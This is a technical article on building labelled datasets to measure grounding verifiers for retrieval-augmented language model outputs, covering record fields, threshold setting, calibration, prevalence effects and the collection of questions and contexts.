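# Building labelled datasets to test grounding verifiers for language model outputs

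## What a grounding verifier does and what a labelled record contains

A grounding verifier automatically checks whether source material supports the text a language model has written from it, and returns a score or a verdict. Developers use verifiers to catch unsupported statements, often called hallucinations, before a reader relies on them. Verifiers also make mistakes. To measure how often, developers run them on examples for which somebody has already worked out the right answer. A collection of these examples is a labelled dataset, and each example is a record.

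Most of the text that verifiers check comes from retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Friel, Belyi and Sanyal (2024), who built the large RAG dataset RAGBench, describe a RAG system as a retriever, which searches a collection of documents for material relevant to a question, and a language model, which writes a response from the question and the retrieved material. A program pastes the retrieved passages into the model's prompt, usually with an instruction to answer from them. The collection might hold a company's policies, customer records or source code. In agent systems, the model can also run a search, read the result and search again before it answers. The passages, documents or data that reach the model in these ways are its context. A model can ignore good context, and many contexts are flawed. *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (2026) lists stale, irrelevant, incomplete and badly ranked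 documents among the reasons retrieval alone does not amount to grounding.

### What goes in and what comes out

At its simplest, a verifier takes a document and a claim and returns a number. *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024), which introduced a family of small checking models, writes this as M(D, c), where D is the document and c is the claim, normally one sentence of a response. The claim counts as supported if the number is above a threshold, and as unsupported otherwise. *MiniCheck* sets the threshold at 0.5 by default, the midpoint of the scale. If there are several documents, only one needs to support the claim. For whole responses, *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) adopts a strict rule under which a response is supported only if every claim in it is.

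Cloud companies sell verifiers as a service. Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* documents one that takes an answer and a set of reference texts, and returns an overall score from 0 to 1 along with the passages that support each claim. In its worked example, which uses two short texts about the film *Titanic*, an answer scores 0.54 when one sentence names James Cameron as director and another names Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet as stars. The second sentence gets no citation because a partly supported claim counts as unsupported, even though Winslet did star in the film. The overall score roughly tracks the fraction of claims with support, so an answer with one invented sentence out of ten would still score about 0.9.

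Amazon's equivalent, described in AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, also takes the user's question and returns a relevance score alongside the grounding score. If the source names the capitals of the UK and Japan and the user asks about Japan, a response that London is the capital of the UK is grounded but irrelevant. The service can block every response that scores below a threshold, which is 0.7 in AWS's example.

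A general-purpose language model can also act as a verifier if it is given the right prompt. *BELIEFRAG* (2026) prompts the model to use only the evidence shown, without outside knowledge, and to return several numbers between 0 and 1, including one for support and one for conflict. *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (Bouke, 2026) instead uses a language model to compute how likely each sentence of a finished answer is with and without the context. If the likelihood barely drops when the context is removed, the sentence probably did not come from it. This measures dependence on the context, which is only a clue to support. All these designs produce a number that needs a threshold, and the same labelled records can test them all.

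### Support and truth

A claim is grounded in a context when the context supports it. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) defines this idea more precisely in a standard called Attributable to Identified Sources. A statement s is attributable to a source P if an ordinary hearer would, with a chosen level of confidence, agree with the sentence "According to P, s".

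The running example is a conversation about George Harrison. The user asks for his first solo album, then for his age when it came out, and the system answers that he was 25. Nobody can test "he was 25 years old" by itself, so the first step is to spell out what it means in the conversation, which is that George Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out. The second step is to compare that statement with the source, a Wikipedia paragraph that gives his date of birth (25 February 1943) and the album's release date (November 1968). The paragraph doesn't give his age at the time, but the statement still passes because a reader can work it out by subtraction. A sentence with no clear meaning fails at the first step and is never compared with the source.

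The test does not check whether the source is correct. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately do not judge factuality; they take the source as given and leave its quality to other measurements. Bouke also excludes the source's correctness, arguing that a RAG system is meant to answer from its passages.

A statement can be true and still fail because the context doesn't support it. In *RAGTruth*, a dataset of nearly 18,000 model responses that people checked by hand, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) give the example of a restaurant description which adds that the place takes credit cards. This is very likely true, but nothing in the context bears on it, so the annotators marked it as unsupported. They applied the same rule throughout and added a tag to unsupported statements that might well be true. Of the 14,289 stretches of text they marked, 1,928 (13.5%) have this tag. The paper defends this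 strictness on the grounds that models often get such details wrong when they fill them in from memory, partly because the memory is out of date. A verifier that used its own knowledge of the world could wrongly pass many of those 1,928 stretches by this standard.

A response can also be false even though the retrieved documents support it. Suppose a bank has raised a monthly charge from $10 to $12, but the retriever fetches the old fee schedule. The answer "$10" is false, but a grounding verifier should pass it because it matches the schedule. Checking the response against the schedule cannot reveal that the schedule is out of date.

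A claim is "unsupported" if the context either contradicts it or does not address it. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jenkins and Cardei, 2026) calls the first kind refuted and the second ungrounded. *MiniCheck* merges them because contradictions are rare in its test data. A dataset can record the two kinds separately, and they can still be merged into one label when evaluating a verifier.

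### The fields of a record

One record from RAGTruth shows most of what a dataset needs to keep.

| Field | Content in the ultrasound record |
|---|---|
| Question | "how to prepare to get an ultrasound?" |
| Context | Retrieved passages. One recommends 3D ultrasounds between 20 and 32 weeks for good pictures, and puts the best pictures between 24 and 30 weeks. |
| Response | Bulleted advice, including a 3D appointment "between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy for the best pictures" |
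| Label | Unsupported: the annotators marked the quoted phrase as an evident conflict with the context |
| Reason | The passage's 24 to 30 weeks, set beside the response's 20 to 32 |

The passage contains both ranges, but the response gives the range for good pictures as the range for the best ones. A verifier that mostly matched words would find nearly all of the phrase in the passage and accept it. Godbole and Jia found that in summaries and long answers, real verifiers caught only about half of the unsupported claims that copied most of their wording from the source.

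The label is also debatable, because the passage does recommend 20 to 32 weeks and the dispute is only over the word "best". None of this advice helps anyone prepare for an ultrasound, but that is a failure of relevance rather than grounding. Another bullet, which advises waiting until at least 17 weeks to learn the baby's sex, has clear support in the passage. The whole response is labelled unsupported because of a single phrase, and a later reader would have to guess which one if the record didn't mark it and give the reason.

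Each field has a job.

The question fixes what the response means. "25 years old" is an answer to something, and nobody can label it without knowing to what.

The context has to be the exact text the model received, not a link or a page title. Jenkins and Cardei give the example of a claim that fewer than 40,626 coronavirus cases had been confirmed on 10 February 2020. One revision of a Wikipedia paragraph lists 40,625 cases, which supports the claim, and another lists 40,627, which refutes it. If a dataset stored only the article's title, nobody could check the label.

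A labelled record should contain the full, unedited response, even when the label applies to one sentence, because pronouns and incomplete statements depend on the surrounding sentences for their meaning. The character positions of the marked text are also worth keeping. Bouke used them to convert RAGTruth's marked phrases into sentence labels.

It matters which model generated a response. Models differ widely in how often they make errors, so an error rate pooled across unnamed models doesn't describe any system in use. In RAGTruth, six models each responded to the same 2,965 inputs. Annotators found unsupported content in 406 of GPT-4's responses (14%) and 1,953 of Mistral-7B-Instruct's (66%).

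The prompt shows what the model was supposed to do. RAGTruth's question-answering prompt restricted the model to three passages and included a set reply to use if they didn't contain the answer. Its summarization prompt contained only a request for a summary of a given length. A model that adds background knowledge therefore breaks an explicit instruction when answering questions, but only does the task badly when summarizing. The printed ultrasound example omits the prompt and the model's name, so a dataset builder who copied its layout would have to add them.

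Recording each annotator's identity, as a code or a name, makes it possible to measure disagreement and to trace a careless annotator's work. Rashkin and colleagues had five people judge every item, and a record of only the majority answer would not distinguish a unanimous vote from a three-to-two split. The annotator may also be a machine. The judgment file that NIST, the US standards institute, published for its 2025 TREC evaluation has a column for the judge. In one response, the model gpt-5-mini labelled the support for one sentence and a human labelled the next. Somebody testing a verifier built on gpt-5-mini would want to exclude the rows that model labelled, because agreement with them is weak evidence that the verifier is accurate.

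Builders are more tempted to skip the reason for the label than any other field, because it takes time to write. Rashkin and colleagues required a written justification for every rating in a pilot of 50 to 100 items. They used the justifications to find where annotators were making mistakes, then rewrote the instructions.

### Measuring a verifier from a table of counts

Suppose a verifier scores 1,000 labelled claims and flags every claim that scores below a threshold of 0.5. The counts are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

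| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly unsupported | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Truly supported | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

"Truly" here means according to the labels. Five measures come out of the table:

- Prevalence is the share of all claims that are truly unsupported: 100 / 1,000, or 10%.
- The detection rate is the share of truly unsupported claims that the verifier flags: 80 / 100, or 80%.
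- The false alarm rate is the share of truly supported claims that it flags: 90 / 900, or 10%.
- Precision is the share of flagged claims that are truly unsupported: 80 / 170, or 47%.
- Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of supported claims correctly passed: (80% + 90%) / 2, or 85%.

Ordinary accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 89% here. A verifier that never flagged anything would get 90%, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%. This is the main reason researchers prefer balanced accuracy.

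Raising the threshold flags more claims, both supported and unsupported, so the detection rate and the false alarm rate rise or stay the same. Precision also depends on prevalence, the share of claims that are unsupported. A verifier with an 80% detection rate and a 10% false alarm rate has 84% precision when 40% of claims are unsupported. When only 2% are unsupported, the same verifier has 14% precision, so about six of every seven alarms are false.

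Two verifiers with the same balanced accuracy can differ in how many unsupported claims they catch and how many false alarms they raise. Godbole and Jia found this when they compared two verifiers on ExpertQA, a set of answers to questions written by experts. GPT-4-turbo flagged 53% of the unsupported claims and raised false alarms on 32% of the supported ones. Bespoke-7B had the same balanced accuracy, but it caught more unsupported claims and raised more false alarms. A hospital and a shopping site might reasonably choose different verifiers, and neither could make that choice from balanced accuracy alone.

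Papers also disagree about which class to call positive, which changes what "precision" and "recall" mean. Recall is the share of the positive class that a checker correctly identifies. Niu and colleagues treat hallucinated responses as the positive class, so the 97.9% recall they report for GPT-4-turbo is a detection rate. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a benchmark report led by Tao, Das, Haas and Goldshtein, treats grounded responses as the positive class. On 320 responses with human ratings, its Gemini 2.5 Flash judge, using the newer of two prompts, has a recall of 83.3% and a precision of 85.7%. Reading that recall as a detection rate would badly overrate the judge. The published percentages imply that 252 responses were grounded and 68 were not, and that the judge flagged 33 of those 68, a detection rate of 49%. It also flagged 42 grounded responses, more than half of its 75 flags.

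From here on, unsupported claims are the flagged class. When a paper treats supported claims as positive, as *MiniCheck* does, its true negative rate is the detection rate, and 100% minus its true positive rate is the false alarm rate.

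## Why a threshold cannot be set without labelled data

If those 1,000 claims had no labels, the verifier would still have flagged 170 and passed 830, and anyone with the scores could see how those counts change with the threshold. But nobody could calculate the detection rate, the false alarm rate or precision, because these depend on which claims are truly supported, and the scores don't contain that information.

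A team picks a threshold to get a tolerable mix of missed errors and false alarms. Counting either kind of mistake requires knowing the right answers, and the labels supply those answers, so the team needs them first. Several shortcuts seem to avoid the need for labels. A team might treat 0.5 as a natural dividing line, trust a score that behaves like a probability, borrow error rates from a public benchmark, or switch to a model that answers yes or no and has no threshold.

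### What unlabelled scores show

Many different sets of labels fit the same 1,000 scores. Here are three of them, all with 170 flags.

| Possible state of affairs | Truly unsupported | Correct flags | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fairly good verifier | 100 | 80 | 80% | 10% | 47% |
| A perfect verifier | 170 | 170 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| A verifier no better than a lottery | 100 | 17 | 17% | 17% | 10% |

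Collecting more scores without labels doesn't help. With a million scores, we could confirm very precisely that the verifier flags 17% of claims, but we still couldn't rule out any of the three possibilities.

The one good use of unlabelled scores is to set the reviewers' workload. If a team's reviewers can read 170 claims a day, the team can use the scores to find the threshold that sends them 170. But the team can't tell from the scores how many of those claims are real errors, or how many errors are among the claims that weren't sent.

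A developer who plots the scores may see one clump near 0 and another near 1, but the gap between them isn't a reliable place for the threshold either. The gap is evidence that the verifier separates two kinds of claim, but it may be separating claims that reword the source from claims that copy it, rather than unsupported claims from supported ones. Godbole and Jia found that all five verifiers they studied were more likely to flag a supported claim when its wording had little in common with the source.

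### The midpoint of the scale

The meaning of a 0.5 threshold depends on how a verifier's designers scaled its output. For example, the checker QAFactEval returns scores from 0 to 5, while SummaC-ZS returns scores from −1 to 1. When *MiniCheck* compared them in 2024, it set each checker's threshold at the midpoint of its range, 2.5 for QAFactEval and 0 for SummaC-ZS. The aim was to test every checker as someone would use it on a new task, with no labelled examples to tune on. This rule is fair for comparing checkers, but it gives no reason to think that any of them makes an acceptable mix of errors at its midpoint.

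The researchers also ran the comparison with tuned thresholds on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark they had built by pooling existing datasets of documents, claims and human labels (ten at the time). For each checker and dataset, they chose a threshold on one set of labelled claims and measured balanced accuracy on another.

| Checker | Average balanced accuracy at the midpoint | With tuned thresholds |
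|---|---|---|
| SummaC-CV | 62.1% | 71.3% |
| QAFactEval | 66.5% | 69.4% |
| SummaC-ZS | 67.9% | 70.4% |
| AlignScore | 70.4% | 72.2% |
| MiniCheck-FT5 | 74.7% | 75.1% |

SummaC-CV gained nine points when only its cut-off changed. On one dataset, FactCheck-GPT, it rose from 53.4%, barely better than guessing, to 74.3%. With both cut-offs at their midpoints, SummaC-CV trailed the related SummaC-ZS by almost six points, but after tuning it led by about one point, so anyone who had chosen between them at their midpoints would have chosen the worse one.

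These checkers are now old, and MiniCheck-FT5, the best of them, gained only 0.4 points from threshold tuning. LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, written when Claude 3.5 Sonnet was a new entry, reports that frontier language models also benefit little from tuning, though it still encourages people to explore it in practice. *MiniCheck* explains the small gains by noting that most checkers return scores near the ends of the range, so a small shift in the threshold reclassifies few claims.

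That may well be right, but balanced accuracy is a poor way to check. Near the threshold that maximizes it, raising the threshold increases the false alarm rate by roughly as much as the detection rate, so balanced accuracy barely changes even though both rates do. Either way, the researchers needed labels to discover that tuning gained so little.

### Calibrated probabilities

Many verifiers return a score that looks like a probability. The score is calibrated if 80% of the claims that score 0.8 are supported, and so on along the scale. Even with a calibrated score, flagging only claims that score below 0.01 does not guarantee a false alarm rate under 1%. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which the rate is about 50%. The paper is about checking the multi-step work of AI agents, but the same arithmetic applies to claims.

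Of 20,000 claims, a calibrated verifier might score 19,800 at 0.005 and the other 200 at 0.5. Calibration means that 99 of the low-scoring claims (0.5% of 19,800) and 100 of the others (half of 200) are supported, for a total of 199. A threshold of 0.01 flags all the low-scoring claims, including 99 of the 199 supported ones.

The score gives the share of low-scoring claims that are supported, whereas the false alarm rate is the share of supported claims that score low, so the two have different denominators. In this example, so few claims are supported that 99.5% of the flags are correct even though the verifier flags half of the supported claims.

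Someone who knew that the scores were calibrated could set a threshold without labels. They could work out the 50% from the scores alone, as above, and then look for a threshold with a better result. But the only way to check that the scores are calibrated is to see how often claims with a given score turn out to be supported, and that takes labels.

The labels also have to come from the population of claims the verifier will be used on. Suppose a score is calibrated on a dataset where half the claims are unsupported, and a claim scores 0.1. The odds that it is supported are 1 to 9. Suppose the verifier is then used on a system where only 5% of claims are unsupported, and that supported and unsupported claims each score as they did before. Supported claims are now 19 times as common as unsupported ones, so the odds become 19 to 9, and a claim that scores 0.1 is 68% likely to be supported.

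A real verifier's scores can be far from the actual share of claims that are supported. In *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, Do Rosario and Atef (2026) tested Jev, a commercial "decision model" that returns a verdict and a probability but writes no text, on 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact. (They work for a company whose product includes claim verification.) They sorted the claims by score into ten groups of about 50. In the group that scored around 0.05, 29% of the claims were supported. A team that trusted those scores would expect one false alarm in every 20 flags from this group, but would get almost six.

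Sadhuka and colleagues also tried recalibrating a verifier's scores on labelled examples, then flagging any task whose score fell below their target false alarm rate. This failed to keep false alarms within the target. Their verifiers rescore a task after every step, which gives each task several chances to be flagged, so the confusion of denominators probably doesn't fully explain the failure.

### How prevalence changes precision

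Precision also depends on prevalence, so a team might know its verifier's error rates and still badly misjudge what share of its flags are correct. Suppose a verifier checks 1,000 claims with a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 10%, which would be excellent by current standards.

If half of 1,000 claims are unsupported, the verifier catches 450 of the 500 unsupported claims and wrongly flags 50 of the 500 supported ones, so its precision is 450 / 500, or 90%. If only 5% are unsupported, it catches 45 of the 50 unsupported claims and wrongly flags 95 of the 950 supported ones, so its precision is 45 / 140, or about 32%.

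With *p* for prevalence, *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false alarm rate, the general formula is:

precision = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

When *p* is small, precision depends mostly on *f*. To get back to 90% precision at 5% prevalence with the same detection rate, the team would need to cut false alarms to 5 among the 950 supported claims, a rate of about 0.5% instead of 10%. A stricter rule for flagging could lower the false alarm rate that far, but it would usually catch fewer errors too, and the team would need labelled claims to measure how many fewer.

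A better verifier reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If one claim in a hundred were unsupported, a verifier that caught 99% of unsupported claims and wrongly flagged 1% of supported ones would have a precision of only 50%.

A team also cannot reliably estimate prevalence from the share of claims the verifier flags. In the 5% case the verifier flags 14% of claims, nearly three times the true error rate. In the 50% case the flagged share equals the true error rate, but only because the 50 missed errors and the 50 false alarms cancel out. The team could not tell from the scores which of these situations it was in.

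### One cut-off on eleven datasets

A team could perhaps avoid labelling by using error rates from a public benchmark, most obviously LLM-AggreFact. The addition of RAGTruth brought the benchmark to eleven datasets, and RAGTruth supplies more than half of the 29,320 claims in its test set. The public ranking uses the average balanced accuracy across the eleven datasets, weighting each equally. In mid-November 2026, decision models held the top five places, with scores ranging from 78.5% to 79.5%. The highest score belonged to nimble-v4-max, made by Bespoke Labs.

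Those figures come from *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026), whose own system also scores 79.5%. Hobbs and Hinson founded the company that sells the system, which combines the answers of three models. The most useful part of the paper for choosing a threshold is a table showing how one of these models behaves by itself. They call it "Reader A" and say only that it is a commercial decision model. They ran it on every test claim and counted claims that scored 0.5 or more as supported. The prevalence and precision columns below follow from their counts and rates.

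| Dataset and type of claim | Prevalence | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN: news summaries of several sentences | 10% | 36.8% | 2.6% | 62% |
| TofuEval-MediaS: summaries of interviews | 24% | 47.1% | 2.3% | 86% |
| ExpertQA: answers to experts' questions | 20% | 51.3% | 29.9% | 30% |
| ClaimVerify: answers from AI search engines | 27% | 55.2% | 8.1% | 72% |
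| TofuEval-MeetB: summaries of council meetings | 19% | 64.7% | 2.7% | 85% |
| AggreFact-XSum: one-sentence news summaries | 49% | 75.1% | 23.5% | 75% |
| LFQA: long answers to everyday questions | 41% | 75.2% | 5.4% | 91% |
| RAGTruth: answers, summaries and descriptions | 8% | 78.9% | 7.3% | 48% |
| REVEAL: steps in a model's reasoning | 77% | 80.8% | 4.8% | 98% |
| WiCE: Wikipedia sentences and their citations | 69% | 83.4% | 11.7% | 94% |
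| FactCheck-GPT: single facts from chatbot answers | 76% | 83.9% | 21.3% | 93% |

Someone who had tested Reader A only on FactCheck-GPT would expect it to catch five in six unsupported claims, but it catches only 21 of 57 on the news summaries in AggreFact-CNN. The AggreFact-CNN sample is small, but its margin of error, about 12 points either way, is too small to explain the 47-point gap.

The false alarm rate varies just as much, and it doesn't simply rise with the detection rate. ExpertQA has the highest false alarm rate and one of the lowest detection rates, and seven out of ten flags there are wrong. LFQA and RAGTruth have fairly similar error rates, but precision is 91% on LFQA and 48% on RAGTruth, mostly because prevalence differs.

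The authors have a commercial interest in their three-model system outperforming its component models, and they admit that a different prompt might have improved Reader A's results. Both are reasons to be careful about the level of these numbers, but they cast less doubt on how widely the numbers vary, since every row uses the same prompt and cut-off.

Some of the variation surely comes from the datasets rather than the model. A claim in AggreFact-CNN is a whole summary, typically about three sentences long, and one wrong detail makes all of it unsupported, whereas a claim in FactCheck-GPT is a single fact. The datasets' annotators also followed different instructions. These differences don't make 0.5 any safer, because a company's claims will have their own length, subject matter and labelling rules, and the company can't tell in advance which row of the table they will resemble.

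### Similar scores, different errors

Godbole and Jia found the same instability in 2025 with older verifiers. They split RAGTruth into its four parts, for a total of 14 datasets, and compared each verifier's detection rate with the share of supported claims it correctly passed. For both GPT-4-turbo and Bespoke-7B, the two best verifiers in their study, the two rates differed by more than 20 percentage points on 7 of the 14 datasets. GPT-4-turbo caught 29% of the unsupported claims in AggreFact-CNN and 86% of those in FactCheck-GPT.

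On ExpertQA, where the two verifiers tied on balanced accuracy, Bespoke-7B's false alarm rate was 47%, 15 points above GPT-4-turbo's.

Differences like this matter when a team uses a verifier to estimate how often a system makes things up. In TofuEval-MediaS, human annotators labelled 19% of the sentences in one system's interview summaries as unsupported. GPT-4-turbo flagged 6% of that system's sentences, and MiniCheck-RBTA, a small specialized checker, flagged 31%. The two verifiers have almost identical balanced accuracy on this dataset, 68.5% and 68.8%.

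The errors grow when the team judges whole summaries, because one flagged sentence is enough to fail a summary. People found something unsupported in 49% of this system's summaries, but the estimate was 19% using GPT-4-turbo's flags and 79% using MiniCheck-RBTA's. A manager might release the system based on the 19% estimate but would probably cancel it based on the 79% estimate.

Agreement between two verifiers is not a very safe substitute for labels, and verifiers often disagree about which claims are errors. Godbole and Jia took all the claims that either GPT-4-turbo or Bespoke-7B flagged and found that the share flagged by both was below 50% on 5 of the 14 datasets. Even when verifiers agree, they can both be wrong. When Do Rosario and Atef compared Jev with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the two gave the same verdict on 420 of the 495 claims, and both were wrong on 66 of those 420. If their mistakes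 had been independent, they would have been wrong together on about 22. Models tend to fail on the same claims, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks.

### Verifiers that answer yes or no

The most recent objection is that setting a threshold is a problem only for older, small checkers with awkward scores. A team can now ask a frontier model whether the context supports the claim and get a yes or no, so there is no score and no threshold to set.

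GPT-6 Astra is a good test of this because it gave Do Rosario and Atef only the one-word verdict they asked for. OpenAI's interface rejected their request for the underlying probabilities. On the benchmark's usual measure, averaged over the eleven datasets, Astra scored 73.8% and the far cheaper Jev scored 73.3%, a difference well within the margin of error. But their mistakes differed, with Astra passing 14.1% of the unsupported claims and Jev passing 23.2%, a gap too large to put down to chance.

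Astra's vigilance also produced more false alarms. The published figures imply that it flagged 79 of the 297 supported claims (27%), while Jev flagged 54 (18%). Astra therefore has a strict operating point, which is a particular combination of detection and false alarms. This operating point resulted from the model's training and the wording of the prompt, and nobody chose it by looking at the error rates. The prompt instructed Astra to reject a claim if any "materially important" part of it was missing, contradicted or embellished. Deciding how much a detail has to matter before it counts as material amounts to setting a threshold.

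The wording of the instructions needs care for the same reason. Jev's instructions listed wrong names and entities as grounds for rejecting a claim, but Astra's originally didn't. The missing line was added before publication, and Astra was run again on every claim. Asking Astra to reason harder, by contrast, only lowered the share of unsupported claims it passed from 14.1% to 13.1%.

The operating point of a yes-or-no verifier also changes with the material. Godbole and Jia's results for GPT-3.5-turbo, a much older model, show this within a single kind of task. It flagged too few sentences in interview summaries from all six summarization systems, by 1 to 6 percentage points, and too many in council meeting summaries from all six, by 10 to 21 points. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but Reader A's results from November 2026 are a reason not to assume that those mistakes are spread evenly.

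Suppose that a company deploys Astra with this prompt, that 5% of the claims it checks are unsupported, and that the error rates from the 495 claims still hold. About 15% of the flags would be correct. If that is too low for the company, it can't adjust a threshold, because Astra doesn't return a score. It has to reword the prompt, which could change both error rates by an unknown amount, and then measure them again on labelled claims.

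## Collecting questions, retrieved context and responses

A company that wants to measure how well a verifier works on its own system's claims needs records that resemble what that system produces. The questions, contexts and responses it chooses determine how many errors the dataset contains and how hard they are to catch.

Three public datasets show how researchers have made these choices. RAGTruth, the source of the ultrasound record, is the oldest. *GaRAGe* (Sorodoc, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of questions and retrieved passages built at Amazon. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) introduced TRIVIA+, which has much longer contexts than RAGTruth.

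| | RAGTruth | GaRAGe | TRIVIA+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 989 web search questions, 1,033 businesses to describe, 943 news articles to summarize | 2,366 questions that a language model wrote and people filtered | Questions from five existing datasets |
| Context | Three passages per question, trimmed business records with reviews, or a news article | 35,351 passages from the web and private collections | The source datasets' own reference texts, up to 94,000 characters long |
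| Responses | 17,790, one from each of six models for every input | One human-written answer per question | 3,224, from three models |
| What people labelled | Phrases in the responses | The relevance of each passage | Sentences in the responses |

GaRAGe cannot test a verifier as it stands, because its annotators judged passages rather than model responses. Its human-written answers contain too few unsupported claims to serve instead. In a check of 300 answers, 97% of the claims had support in at least one passage, leaving only about 70 that did not. A builder could still take GaRAGe's questions and passages, generate responses to them and label those.

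### Questions

A system's own logs are the best first source of questions, because they contain the real mix of topics, typing errors and incomplete questions. They also contain follow-ups such as "and for students?", so the builder should save the earlier turns of the conversation too. But a system that hasn't launched has no logs, and logs from the spring contain nothing about a product released in the summer. People may also stop asking the kinds of question the system handles badly.

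Existing question sets are cheap and easy to share. However, models have probably seen many of the well-known ones in training and can answer from memory, which is less likely with a company's private documents. The choice of set also strongly affects the error rate. In TRIVIA+, the share of unsupported responses is 14% for questions about COVID-19 research, 18% for the web searches in MS MARCO, 29% for Natural Questions and 32% for TriviaQA. It reaches 50% for DROP, whose questions require reasoning over a paragraph, such as counting or subtraction.

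DROP supplies 1,339 of the 3,224 responses. Without it, the overall error rate of the responses would fall from 35% to 24%. A verifier whose own error rates stayed the same would therefore have noticeably lower precision on TRIVIA+ without DROP. The response error rates are all probably higher than normal, because the dataset's builders favoured questions that their largest model seemed to have answered badly.

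Experts can write questions about rare cases where a mistake would have serious consequences, such as an unusual drug interaction. But experts know the documents and tend to use the same vocabulary, which makes retrieval easier than it is for ordinary users' questions.

A language model can write questions in bulk. For GaRAGe, a model planned web searches around a set of seed topics, a search engine ran them, and the model combined the results into questions that need information from several sources. Software removed badly formed questions, near-duplicates and questions that didn't name a specific person, place or other entity. Annotators then removed questions that were harmful, rested on a false premise or didn't seek information.

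The questions that pass these filters are varied and hard, but real users ask many of the questions that the filters remove. Some name nothing specific, such as "Why did my payment fail?" Others contain a false premise that the model may accept, as when a customer asks why the bank abolished a fee that it still charges. A verifier's test set should include both kinds.

A reasonable plan is to take most questions from logs, ask experts to write questions for the known gaps, and record where each question came from. The team can then calculate error rates separately for each source.

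### Questions the context cannot answer

Sometimes the retriever doesn't find the answer, and the right response is to decline. GaRAGe's annotators judged the passages insufficient for 427 of the 2,366 questions (18%). This happened more often with fast-changing topics and with private documents.

Sorodoc and colleagues gave all the questions to eleven models. On the 427 questions with insufficient passages, GPT-4o declined to answer most often, at 31%, and Mistral least often, at 5%. When the passages were sufficient, no model declined more than 3.3% of the time. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may be better at declining.

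GPT-4o therefore answered about 294 questions that it should have declined. Developers badly need a verifier for responses like these, and a dataset of only answerable questions wouldn't contain any. The builder still has to label each response individually, because a model given irrelevant passages may invent an answer or may summarize the passages accurately, producing a response that is grounded but useless.

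The dataset should also include refusals. "I couldn't find that in the documents" is often what the prompt asks for, but a verifier might flag it because no passage supports it. Chen and colleagues gave annotators one checkbox for whether the article could answer the question and another for whether the response declined to answer. With both fields, a team can measure false alarms on correct refusals and find cases where the model declined even though the source contained the answer.

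Vectara, a company that sells retrieval and verification software, runs a public leaderboard of how often models make unsupported statements when they summarize articles. The leaderboard excludes refusals from the error rate and reports the share of articles each model summarized next to it. Without that share, readers couldn't tell whether a model had improved its ranking by refusing the difficult articles.

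### Saving the context

The builder should save the retrieved text as it appeared in the model's prompt, after the software had ranked, trimmed and formatted it. Annotators should see this text unedited, because tidying it can change the correct label.

Deleting irrelevant passages, the most obvious ones to remove, can change whether a response counts as supported. In GaRAGe, 27% of the passages are irrelevant and another 8% are outdated. Sorodoc and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge whether every factual sentence in a response had support, first from all the passages and then from the relevant ones alone. The share of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's responses that passed fell from 68% to 52%. If a builder had kept only the relevant passages, about one response in six would have changed from supported to unsupported, even though the model had taken its statements from text it received.

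The amount of irrelevant text depends on the collection. On average, 86% of the passages were relevant for GaRAGe's broad questions about topics on the web, compared with 48% for questions about a collection of emails from Enron, the failed energy company. A company with a messy internal archive shouldn't assume that its retriever will return as high a share of relevant passages as one searching the web. It also shouldn't add irrelevant passages at random to make up the difference. GaRAGe includes a subset with randomly selected snippets. These make hard examples but don't show what a working retriever would return.

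Truncation matters just as much, because it can change the correct label. The instructions for TRIVIA+'s annotators include a report on an Olympic water polo match, cut off after the words "scoring on 3". The response states that the US team scored on 3 of 5 attempts with an extra player. The expected label is unsupported, because the text never gives the number of attempts. The full article may well continue with "of their 5 attempts", so anyone who later checked the response against the full article would probably choose the opposite label.

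A label can also depend on dates and formatting. In another example from the instructions, a page from 1 August 2024 gives a bank's share price "today" as 39.53, and the response gives that as the price on 8 August. Annotators should mark this as a contradiction, which they can do only if the record includes the page's date. RAGTruth's business records contain empty fields marked "null", which some models read as "no". Replacing "null" with "no" to make the records easier to read would make those errors undetectable.

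Niu and colleagues simplified RAGTruth's contexts before the models wrote their responses, so the labels are still valid. They kept only questions about daily life, with three passages for each question. The business records cover only restaurants and nightlife venues, and each has eight information fields, such as parking and Wi-Fi, and at most three customer reviews. These limits made annotation easier, but they also mean that RAGTruth provides little evidence about how a verifier would handle 20 passages from a set of engineering manuals.

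### Long contexts

The longest context in RAGTruth's question-answering part is about 2,800 characters, roughly a page of text. Half of TRIVIA+'s contexts are longer, and the longest would fill one or two short book chapters. Chen and colleagues tested six detectors on TRIVIA+ and reported F1, the harmonic mean of precision and the detection rate, for three bands of context length. The last row of the table gives the share of unsupported responses in each band across the whole dataset.

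| Detector | Under 1,000 characters | 1,000 to 5,000 | Over 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned on labelled examples | 0.725 | 0.702 | 0.504 |
| SelfCheckGPT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.739 | 0.732 | 0.508 |
| SelfCheckGPT with a small GPT-4 model | 0.700 | 0.632 | 0.506 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a judge | 0.712 | 0.722 | 0.621 |
| The same judge with three worked examples | 0.711 | 0.732 | 0.594 |
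| The same judge with an optimized prompt | 0.701 | 0.725 | 0.535 |
| *Unsupported responses* | *40.0%* | *36.6%* | *27.8%* |

(SelfCheckGPT generates several answers to the same question and checks whether they agree.)

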